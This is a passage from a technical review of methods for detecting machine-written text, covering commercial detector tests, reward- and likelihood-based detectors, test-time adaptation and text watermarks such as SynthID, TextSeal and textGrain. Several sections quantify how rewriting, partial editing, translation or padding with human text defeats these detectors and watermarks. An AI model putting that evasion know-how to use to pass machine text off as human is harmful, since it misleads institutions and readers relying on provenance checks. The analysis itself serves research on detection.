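Frequent updates do not close this gap. Pangram released version 3.1 on 16 January (Emi, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 3.1*, 2026) and announced version 3.2 on 27 February (Thai, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out six days later. Version 3.3.2 missed most rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, which came out that August.

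Retraining can also extend a detector to machine-edited text. For version 3.0, Pangram had three commercial models edit human texts using 303 editing instructions, and labelled each result with the amount of machine editing. Retraining also helps with text disguised by rewriting tools. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* (2026) reports that, in a test, an earlier Pangram classifier caught 73.07% of such text and a version trained to handle it caught 93.66%.

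Pangram replaced its version 3 series with a new detector in 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the company's figure of one mistake per 24,000 documents. No independent test of the new detector appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the best outside evidence comes from tests of earlier versions.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

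In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. The passages were news articles, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, extracts from novels and résumés. For every passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart similar in content and length.

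Detectors that are kept updated can work very well on models that are a few months old. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every combination of model and genre, while the lowest figure was 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.960 for GPTZero. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's text and never updated scored between 0.40 and 0.78.

Jabarian and Imas also propose a "policy cap", in which an institution sets the false positive rate it will accept and then compares detectors at that rate. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists work, reports a more mixed ranking, in which Pangram missed about 2–4% of machine texts, GPTZero 0–2% and Originality.ai 10–40%. A detector's rank evidently depends on the measure and the threshold.

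Two features of the design may make the detectors look more accurate than they are. The economists chose some thresholds using the same texts on which they reported results. With 100 human restaurant reviews, a 0.5% cap on false positives allows none, so one unusual review could change the threshold. Pangram may also have trained on some of the human passages, because they came from public collections and it trains on public collections of reviews and books.

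Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a later test with detector versions from June 2026. The test used 495 human passages written before ChatGPT, each about 500 words long, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote some passages in their ordinary style and others that imitated a particular author.

| Type of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
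|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Ordinary machine passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors were almost perfect on ordinary machine text but missed an average of 13% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a success would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

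Even zero errors on 495 passages would be consistent with an actual false positive rate as high as 0.6%. Each author supplied five passages, so the passages are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

The same model versions wrote the imitations and the ordinary passages, so no new release caused these misses. Chatbots remained recognisable when they imitated reviewers in the earlier test by Rivera Soto and colleagues. However, that method judged ten passages at once and used examples from the model in question, while Epoch AI's detectors judged one passage at a time without examples.

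### Using the reward as a sign of machine writing

Developers tune models to earn high rewards, so a high reward might indicate machine text. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) scored human and machine texts with an open reward model of 500 million parameters, which generally gave the machine texts higher scores. On GPT-4's stories, these scores had an AUROC of 0.93 before any training for detection.

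The tuning formula shows why this can work. Rearranged, it gives

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\log Z.$$

Ranking answers to a single request by reward is the same as ranking them by how much tuning raised their probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score better separates the tuned model's text from the starting model's at any given false positive rate. This result does not apply exactly in practice, because the detector's reward model differs from the one used in tuning and people do not write exactly like the starting model.

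At a 1% false positive rate, the unmodified reward model caught only 16.7% of GPT-4's texts, averaged over news, stories and biomedical answers. Lee and colleagues then trained it further on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_M)-r(y_H)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert r(b)-r_0(b)\rVert,$$

where $y_M$ and $y_H$ are the machine and human answers, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $r_0$ is the reward model before this training. The first term widens the gap between machine and human scores. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the scores on examples $b$ from the model's original training close to their old values, so that it does not simply memorise ChatGPT's habits.

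Training with the first term alone raised detection to 38.9%, and adding the second raised it to 59.3%. Lee and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite half of each human answer, and trained the reward model to give these mixtures scores between those of the human and machine versions. This raised detection to 77.0%.

The detector, ReMoDetect, had an average AUROC of 0.98 on GPT-4 and 0.99 on Claude 3 Opus, though its training text came from neither model. On Gemini Pro it reached only 0.82. It also worked on a version of OLMo that had instruction training but no preference tuning, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because instruction examples already reflect human preferences. ReMoDetect may instead have learned the general style of chatbots from ChatGPT's answers, in which case its success depends less on the reward than its design suggests.

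### Tuning the scoring model towards machine style

A likelihood detector can fail because its scoring model finds a chatbot's favourite words surprising. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*, used preference tuning to correct this. They took 500 human texts, had GPT-3.5 polish each one, and trained the scoring model to prefer the polished versions. Their method, ImBD, maximises the average of

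$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(x_M)}{p_0(x_M)}-\beta\log\frac{p(x_H)}{p_0(x_H)}\right),$$

where $x_M$ and $x_H$ are the polished and original texts, $p$ is the scoring model's probability and $p_0$ is its probability before training. This is the objective of DPO, with machine text as the preferred answer. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so the scoring model mainly learns style. The detector then computes the Fast-DetectGPT score as usual. On text that GPT-4o had polished, Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC about 0.20 higher than Fast-DetectGPT's.

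Fu and colleagues argue that this objective teaches the wrong task. It keeps the scoring model close to its old probabilities and trains it to imitate GPT-3.5, when its only job is to separate two kinds of text. Their method, DetectAnyLLM, trains the Fast-DetectGPT score $d$ directly, by minimising the average of

$$|d(x_H)|+|\gamma-d(x_M)|.$$

With $\gamma=100$, training pushes the scores of human texts towards 0 and those of machine texts towards 100. Fu and colleagues trained their detector with the same scoring model and data as ImBD, then tested both detectors on text from 17 newer models. The table shows the share of machine texts each one caught at a 5% false positive rate.

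| Detector | New text | Polished text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 43% | 12% | 10% |
| ImBD | 41% | 27% | 29% |
| DetectAnyLLM | 78% | 78% | 78% |

On new text, ImBD caught slightly less machine-written text than Fast-DetectGPT, even though its AUROC was higher (0.86 compared with 0.78). DetectAnyLLM's results are more impressive, because 500 texts polished by an old model, GPT-3.5, were enough to train a detector that worked on many later models. The later models' writing must therefore share some patterns with GPT-3.5's. But DetectAnyLLM still missed more than a fifth of the machine-written text at a fairly lenient threshold.

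A developer can also improve this kind of detector without collecting new text, by changing the scoring model. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with a newer Qwen model less than a fifth of its size, detection in a similar test on rewritten text rose from 76% to 86%.

### If the reward changes

None of these three studies tested what happens when a developer deliberately changes what its training rewards. To show what to expect, the table extends the three-phrasing example with a third release, whose training gives "shows" the highest reward and "highlights" the lowest. Each score is an average over 100 choices, and a higher score means more machine-like. The third column assumes that training has made the scoring model's probabilities match the first release's, and the last column adds up the first release's rewards.

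| Writer | Fast-DetectGPT, original scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT, scoring model trained on first release | First release's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | −20.9 | 70 |
| First release, favours "highlights" | −13.2 | 0 | 176 |
| Second release, favours "suggests" | −5.3 | −14.4 | 105 |
| Third release, favours "shows" | 8.0 | −32.7 | 9 |

The original scoring model wrongly rates text from the first release as less machine-like than human text. Training the scoring model on that release, or using its reward, corrects the mistake. The two resulting detectors also rate text from the second release as more machine-like than human text, though by a smaller margin, because both releases use "shows" less than people do. These detectors fail on the third release, which uses "shows" more than people do, while the original scoring model succeeds.

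A detector of this kind can therefore stay accurate when the reward changes, if the old and new rewards share some preferences. ReMoDetect's results on models from several companies suggest that rewards used in practice often overlap in this way, perhaps because raters everywhere like clear, complete answers. Its weaker result on Gemini Pro suggests that the overlap varies. There may be less overlap for models trained on tasks with checkable answers instead of preference tuning.

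A company could also remove the signal on purpose. Lee and colleagues suggest using ReMoDetect's reward model in training, so that machine text receives a wide spread of scores, as human text does. This might make the writing more natural, but it would make ReMoDetect less useful.

### Learning from the texts under examination

Test-time adaptation retrains a detector on the unlabelled texts it has to judge. It relies on one model's texts resembling one another, so that several hundred abstracts from an unfamiliar model form a recognisable group even though a single one may look human.

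Ren and colleagues mainly use a method that needs labelled examples of only one class. To detect a new model, they start with texts known to be human and a batch of unlabelled texts, some human and some machine-written. In principle, the method looks for a classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f P_U\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_H\big(f(x)=\text{human}\big)=1,$$

where $P_U$ and $P_H$ are the shares of the unlabelled batch and of the known human texts. The classifier has to accept all the known human writing while labelling as little of the batch as human as it can. The procedure approximates this in steps:

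1. Train a classifier to separate the known human texts from the batch.
2. Estimate how much of the batch is human. Suppose 20% of the known human texts score above 0.9 for human writing, and 10% of the batch does. If no machine text scores that high, half the batch must be human.
3. Set aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human.
4. Treat the rest as machine-written, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

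Ren and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small encoder, to classify single sentences from scientific abstracts. An ordinary classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Classifiers adapted using unlabelled text from the model under test did about as well as those trained on labelled text from it, and sometimes better.

Adaptation also helped with text that the researchers had rewritten to evade detection. Pangram detected 96.0% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27.0% of the rewritten ones, while an adapted classifier detected 93.3% of the rewritten text. The last two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pangram judged whole abstracts and the classifier judged sentences.

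False positives are the main weakness. After three rounds of evasion and retraining, the adapted classifier caught 99% of machine sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on human and machine text, so the classifier must have flagged about 10% of human sentences. Combining results across the sentences of a document could lower that rate, but the experiment did not measure detection at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

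The batch also has to contain enough machine text. In the tests on new models, half of the unlabelled sentences were machine-written, a larger share than many journals would receive. Ren and colleagues found that relatively small amounts were enough against rewritten text. A teacher with one suspicious essay has no batch. An institution may have one, but its verdict on one person's text could then depend on what other people had submitted.

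Adaptation can fail unnoticed because the texts have no labels to check the results against. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) point out that an adapted model may still lose so much accuracy that its operator should withdraw and retrain it. They propose continuous monitoring to detect such cases.

### When human writing changes

Human writing also changes, which makes false positives more common. Researchers cannot easily measure this with recent texts because they do not know which ones a model helped to write. Ren and colleagues treated 2010 as the year chatbots became widespread. They trained a classifier on human abstracts from that year and machine-written counterparts, then tested it on later abstracts up to 2020, nearly all of which people must have written themselves.

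The classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. A popular method that uses word patterns to estimate the overall share of machine writing put that share at 2.3% for the human sentences from 2010 and 15.1% for those from 2020.

To adapt to this change, the researchers reversed the roles of the two classes. They used labelled machine text, which is easy to generate in any year, and an unlabelled batch of current writing. The false positive rate then stayed almost level, at 9.8% in 2010 and 10.2% in 2020, but the detector became worse at detecting machine text.

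A large and varied training set may also help a detector stay accurate. When Ren and colleagues estimated the use of language models in recent abstracts, Pangram 3.3.2 gave a result close to that of their adapted classifier, while their ordinary classifiers gave much higher estimates. Over a longer period, though, every detector needs recent human writing to check its threshold. Ren and colleagues know of no way to get it except paying people to write, and paid writing may differ from what people write for other reasons. People may also pick up habits from the machine text they read.

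Detectors can wrongly flag older human texts even without drift. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) used the timing of online texts to audit a wide range of detectors. It found "considerable false positives", and the detectors flagged liberal political discussion more often than conservative discussion. These results differ from Epoch AI's for Pangram and GPTZero, but Epoch AI tested 500-word passages by established writers, which are very different from social media posts.

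An acceptable average false positive rate can hide differences between groups of writers. If two groups wrote equal numbers of posts and a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of one group's and 1.8% of the other's, its overall false positive rate would be 1%. An institution therefore needs to check the detector's threshold separately for each kind of writing and each group of writers it intends to judge.

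### What each approach needs from a new version

The approaches differ most in what their users must collect after a release.

| Approach | Text needed from the new version | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier, such as Pangram | Labelled | Between the release and the update |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled, in a batch with other texts | When the batch is small or contains little machine text |
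| ReMoDetect, ImBD and DetectAnyLLM | None | When the new version lacks the habits they learned |
| Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars | None | When the scoring model finds the new style surprising |

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, argue that likelihood detectors generalise better than trained classifiers, which need retraining for new models. They improve likelihood detectors by smoothing the scores of neighbouring tokens, which tend to be similar, and by giving less weight to links between tokens near the start of a text, where scores are unstable. These changes reduce random error, but they would not correct a scoring model that assigns low probability to text in a new model version's style, so the detector could still lose accuracy.

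Labelled machine text is the easiest requirement for a vendor to meet, because anyone with access to a new model can generate it. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors needed only about 3,000 rewrites each. Recent human text is scarcer, and every approach needs some of it to set a reliable threshold.

Detecting a failure takes even less text than repairing one. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits of detectors, like the stress tests given to banks. If a detector caught 34% of 300 texts from a new version of a model, the standard error would be less than three percentage points. A few hundred texts generated on the day of release would therefore have revealed a drop as large as Pangram's on GPT-5.4. Users could then have been cautious about "human" verdicts on such text during the ten weeks before the update.

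## Watermarking, which does not depend on style

The detectors described so far all learn or assume what a model's writing looks like, so a new style can defeat them. A watermark avoids this problem because it is a signal that the model's operator adds to the text and tests for with a secret key. The test needs no examples of the model's style, but it works only if the model had enough plausible words to choose from.

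### How a green list marks text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the first watermarks for chatbots in 2023. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, describe how it works. At every token, the program does the following:

1. Combine the secret key with the last few tokens, for example the last two, to produce numbers that look random.
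2. Use those numbers to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, $\gamma$, is usually 0.5.
3. Add a constant, $\delta$, to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by $e^\delta$.
4. Draw the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "shows" a probability of 0.50, "suggests" 0.30 and "highlights" 0.20, and the key puts "shows" on the red list and the other two on the green list. With $\delta=2$, the chance of a green word rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so "shows" may be green in another sentence.

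To test a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the score is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. In an unmarked text of 200 tokens with $\gamma=0.5$, about 100 tokens are green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Fewer than one such text in 50,000 would reach 130 green tokens ($z=4.24$), while more than one in ten would reach 108 ($z=1.13$). A false positive rate of 1% requires a detection threshold of at least 117 green tokens.

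These figures assume that each token has an independent chance of being green. Repetition breaks that assumption because the same preceding tokens always produce the same lists. If a text repeats a phrase twenty times, a detector could count a token that is green by chance twenty times. Fernandez and colleagues therefore count each sequence only once. Ordinary language also favours some sequences over others, so they tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose results came closest to theory. They then confirmed the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

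### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

A green list makes the model choose some words more often than it otherwise would, while a distortion-free watermark replaces only the random draw that picks each token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, defines "distortion-free" to mean that each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, averaged over all possible random numbers from the key.

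The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first such scheme, Gumbel-max sampling, at OpenAI in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If $p_v$ is the token's probability, the model writes the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose "shows", "suggests" and "highlights" receive the numbers 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50. Their values are $0.40^{2}=0.16$, $0.70^{3.33}=0.30$ and $0.50^{5}=0.03$, so the model writes "suggests".

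The rule preserves the probabilities because picking the largest value is the same as picking the smallest value of $-\ln R_v/p_v$. For a random $R_v$, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_v$. The chance that a given event happens first equals its share of the total rate, which is $p_v$ because the rates sum to one.

The chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ over the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while the token "suggests" above adds 1.20. The total for unmarked text of $T$ tokens follows a known distribution with mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$, so the detector can calculate its threshold for any false positive rate.

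A drawback of Gumbel-max sampling is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated sequence leads to the same next token again. A scheme can therefore preserve the probability of each token without preserving the probability of whole answers. An operator can correct for this by sampling the next token normally whenever the sequence of tokens before it has already occurred in the answer.

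### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps some ordinary randomness by holding a tournament between candidate words. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* illustrates the tournament with words that might follow "The weather today is cold and". The key and the preceding words give each candidate three bits, one for each round. The first five columns of the table come from that example, and the last column gives each word's chance of winning with these bits.

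| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 bit | Round 2 bit | Round 3 bit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The program draws eight words using the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It pairs them, and in each pair the word with the higher bit for that round advances, with ties settled at random. In Raschka's tournament, "grey" beats "overcast" in one first-round pair, and the other three pairs are ties. "Grey" and "overcast" remain after the second round, and "grey" wins the final because its third bit is 1. Practical versions use more rounds, and Fernandez and colleagues tested 10, 20 and 30.

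Each round multiplies a word's probability by $1+g-\bar g$, where $g$ is the word's bit and $\bar g$ is the total probability of all words whose bit is 1. In the first round, $\bar g$ is 0.55, so the probability of "grey" rises from 0.50 to $0.50\times1.45=0.725$. Different preceding words would have produced different bits, and the probability of "grey" might have fallen. Over all possible bits, $g$ and $\bar g$ both average one half, so the multiplier averages 1 and the scheme is distortion-free.

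The detector recreates the bits and calculates the average number of ones per word. With three bits per word, unmarked text should average 1.5. Raschka's example uses one marked sentence, though a real test needs far more text. The sentence averages more than 2.2, but replacing "today" with "now" and "grey" with "overcast" lowers the average to 1.7, below the example's threshold of 2.

### Why a new style does not break the test

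None of these tests depends on which words a model uses most often. GPT-4o's frequent use of "tapestry" does not affect a green-list count, because "tapestry" is green after about half of all word sequences and red after the others. If the next release stopped using the word, the operator could keep the same key and threshold. A person who had picked up a chatbot's vocabulary would be no more likely to trigger the test than anyone else. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts watermarking with detectors such as Pangram, which pick up habits like the overuse of "quietly".

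A watermark detector's threshold can also be set without samples of recent human writing. The detector's false positive rate follows from how the key produces its numbers, so changes in human style should not affect it, provided the detector handles repetition correctly. By contrast, Ren and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged more human sentences as people's style changed.

An operator who changes the key has to test each text against both the old and the new one, and every extra key adds a chance of a false positive. Nakajima and Mizuno found that combining 23 style detectors raised false positives in the same way. With a watermark, however, the operator can calculate in advance how low the false positive rate for each key must be. For 23 keys, a rate of 0.043% per key keeps the total at or below 1%.

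A distortion-free watermark also leaves the model's writing style unchanged, so an institution could use a style detector alongside it. The two methods' errors would have different causes, since the style detector relies on how the text reads and watermark detection relies on a key.

### How tuning can weaken a mark

A key can influence only the choices that the model leaves open. In the three-phrasing example, if each phrasing has an even chance of being green and $\delta=2$, 76% of choices are green on average, and 59 choices are enough for an average $z$ of 4. After "The study found that, on the other", the model might give "hand" a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% were split equally between the two lists, only 52% of such choices would be green on average, and it would take about 13,000 choices to reach the same average $z$.

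The tournament has the same limit. In the first round, the average share of winners with a bit of 1 equals one half plus a quarter of the chance that two draws from the model give different words. If the model is certain of the next word, two draws never differ and the share stays at one half, as in unmarked text. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) relates this share to entropy for SynthID and reports a strong positive correlation between the two across several watermark designs.

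Preference tuning often reduces entropy, so it can weaken a watermark even though it cannot mislead the test. For Gumbel-max sampling, Sander and colleagues give a lower limit on the average score of marked text:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_T]\ge T+\left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)H_T,$$

where $H_T$ is the text's total entropy in natural-log units. The table applies this limit to the models from the earlier worked example. The third column is the smallest average lead over unmarked text after 200 choices, in standard deviations. The last is the largest number of choices needed for an average lead of four.

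| Writer | Entropy per choice | Lead after 200 choices | Choices needed for a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 1.03 | 9.4 | 37 |
| Model tuned towards typical text | 0.85 | 7.8 | 53 |
| Release that favours "highlights" | 0.59 | 5.4 | 109 |
| Release that favours "suggests" | 0.40 | 3.7 | 238 |

The likelihood detectors failed on the last two releases, but watermarked text from both still scores well above unmarked text. However, reaching the same confidence takes more than six times as much text from the release that favours "suggests" as from the untuned model. In real text, the model has almost no choice for many tokens, so a passage has to be considerably longer than these figures indicate.

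It is less clear how much real tuning weakens a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues had models of various sizes rewrite existing text with a watermark, and found that small and medium-sized models produced stronger watermarks than large ones because they had higher entropy. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows the effect of size, not tuning. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) treats entropy as the key quantity. It estimates the entropy of a model's answers to each prompt from four unwatermarked 100-token answers, then measures detection separately for groups of prompts with similar entropy.

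The same procedure could measure the effect of tuning. Researchers would watermark text from every published stage of a model such as Olmo 3, using the same scheme, prompts and sampling settings, and compare detection at a fixed false positive rate. Karouzos and colleagues found losses of variety between whole answers, so their results cannot substitute for this test.

### Marking text that offers little choice

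Theorists have asked how much entropy a watermark needs if it also has to survive editing. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, FORC 2026) studies undetectable watermarks, for which no feasible computation without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked output, however many answers it examines. For ordinary vocabularies, earlier undetectable schemes that tolerate changes to a constant fraction of tokens required many tokens whose entropy grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and ordinary prose seldom offers that much choice.

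The new scheme needs only one bit of entropy, equivalent to a fair choice between two words, in a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch of text. It can then survive random replacement of just under half the tokens. The proof assumes that a certain problem about noisy equations is hard to solve, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

No scheme could do much better against a deliberate attacker. Suppose a model writes "Zero" or "One" with equal probability at each of $2L$ positions. By changing up to $L$ tokens, an attacker can turn the output into any of at least half of all possible sequences. If the watermark survives every such change, the detector must flag at least half of all sequences, so it would flag a random unmarked one at least half the time.

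Mazor and colleagues prove much less against an attacker who can insert, delete and replace tokens at will. The share of edits their scheme can survive shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens that have one bit of entropy, so halving the share of such tokens would reduce the share of survivable edits about sixteenfold. This result also rests on a newer, less established assumption. The paper shows that watermarks for low-entropy text are possible in principle, but its guarantees are for very long texts and don't establish how well the scheme would work on an essay.

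TextSeal, a more practical scheme, uses Gumbel-max sampling but switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. Its detector uses a smaller model to estimate the entropy at each token and gives tokens weights between 0.1 and 1, so that tokens with several plausible alternatives count most. The test therefore uses a language model again, but a poor entropy estimate should mainly cause missed detections rather than false positives, because the key's numbers for unmarked text are random whatever the weights, and the threshold takes the weights into account.

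Sander and colleagues report that weighting improved detection significantly and that TextSeal detected more than SynthID-Text at every level of variety between answers. Fernandez and colleagues had earlier found only modest gains from ignoring low-entropy tokens altogether. Their gains may have been smaller because discarding a token loses any evidence it held, or because they watermarked rewritten text.

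Fernandez and colleagues found that most watermarking schemes worked poorly on code, because a program has to keep working after the model rewrites it. Anthropic also notes that code generally carries less of Claude's watermark than other text, although the model has more freedom in how it words comments.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI introduced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains that the key divides the vocabulary into blocks and favours some of them, while each token keeps its average probability. An "entropy budget" limits the information the key can provide about the next token to at most $\beta H$, where $H$ is the token's entropy and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The remaining randomness lets the model give different answers to the same prompt.

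The budget makes the mark weakest where the model had little choice of token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse texts of $n$ tokens in which only a share $n^{-p}$ of the tokens still carries the mark after editing, and the model's chance of choosing anything other than its most likely token is about $n^{-q}$. As texts grow longer, some test can detect textGrain if $p+q<1/2$, and Gumbel-max sampling if $2p+q<1$.

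For example, if $p=0.25$ and $q=0.4$, a tenth of the tokens in a 10,000-token text still carry the mark, and the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5%. Gumbel-max sampling is within its detectable range, since $2p+q=0.9$, but textGrain is not, since $p+q=0.65$. These limits describe texts as their length approaches infinity, so the figures for 10,000 tokens are only an illustration. When the model has a real choice at every token, $q$ is zero and the two conditions are the same. The disadvantage therefore appears only in text where the model has little choice, which tuning can make more common.

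Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy watermark that has the same budget as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the budget itself is not the cause. They trace the difference to the fixed number of columns in the table that links textGrain's random numbers to blocks of words, and show that a growing number of columns can make detection easier.

### Short and edited texts

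*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI set the detection threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to write a correct answer.

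A rough calculation shows why changing a quarter of the words can weaken detection so much. If scores follow a bell curve, a detector that catches 80% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate needs marked text to score an average of 3.17 standard deviations above unmarked text. If each token's score depends on that token and the two before it, changing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves all three unchanged in only $0.75^3$, or 42%, of cases. The average gap then falls to 1.34 standard deviations, and the detector catches about 16% of marked passages at the same false positive rate.

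That is close to the reported 17%, although textGrain may use a different number of preceding tokens and the reported figure may come from passages of a different length. The location of the changes matters as much as their number. Replacing one continuous quarter of the passage instead would leave about three quarters of the scores unchanged, and the detector would still catch roughly half of such passages.

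Adding human text around a marked passage also lowers the overall score. If a detector would catch a marked passage of 400 tokens 95% of the time, the passage's average score is 3.97 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. In a document ten times as long, the gap falls to 1.26, and the detector would catch only about 14% of such documents. TextSeal's detector therefore also searches for marked stretches within a document. Sander and colleagues report that it still detected the watermark with confidence when the marked text was diluted tenfold, while detectors that score the whole document failed.

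A complete rewrite or translation by another program removes most of the evidence, because it replaces nearly all the tokens. OpenAI decided not to release an earlier text watermark. The Decoder (2024) reports that this watermark worked well after small changes but not after translation or rewriting by another model, and that OpenAI considered such evasion "trivial".

Later designs may do better on short passages. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the company's watermark was detectable in 91–95% of 256-token answers, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral found that it outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and *TextSeal2* (2026), a successor to TextSeal, with a similar loss of variety between answers. OpenAI, however, says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. Each company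 chose the texts and settings for comparing its own method with its rivals', so an outside comparison would be more informative than either result.

### Whether a mark changes how a tuned model behaves

Companies tune models to be truthful and to refuse dangerous requests, and a watermark that changes word choices could interfere with that tuning. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a green-list watermark and Gumbel-max sampling on four tuned models. Both methods lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. Effects on safety varied by model and method. Some models appeared safer only because they refused more requests, including harmless ones. The damage was noticeable at temperatures above 0.6, and the paper reports that guiding sampling with a reward model repaired much of it.

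The green-list scheme deliberately changes token probabilities, which explains its result. The Gumbel-max result is more surprising, since that scheme preserves each token's probability when averaged over keys. One key produces one fixed answer to each question, so a test with few keys may have drawn worse answers by chance. Another possible cause is repeated sequences, which can make whole answers less natural.

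Larger tests of distortion-free marks have found no loss of quality. Google showed marked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that the test covered nearly 20 million answers. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal preserved accuracy on 12 sets of test questions, and that people noticed no difference in quality in 6,000 comparisons across five languages. Anthropic also reports no effect on content or creativity in its internal tests. These results make a large general effect unlikely, but user ratings are a poor measure of whether a model has become slightly less truthful or refuses slightly more often.

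### Which companies mark their text

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (September 2026). Anthropic uses a version of the same method. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson describes SynthID as a descendant of the 2022 proposal.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted text watermarks in 2026 to comply with EU rules, but apply them differently. Claude models launched since 2 August carry the mark wherever Anthropic offers them, because the company has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models as of December, including many older ones that gained the mark after their release. Text from these older models may therefore be marked or unmarked, depending on when they generated it.

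Anthropic warns that on six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Low entropy probably explains only part of this. Lowering the temperature weakens a mark by reducing entropy, but the warning also covers raising the temperature, which should increase entropy. Most people cannot test text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. As of December, only approved organisations can do so, through a private preview.

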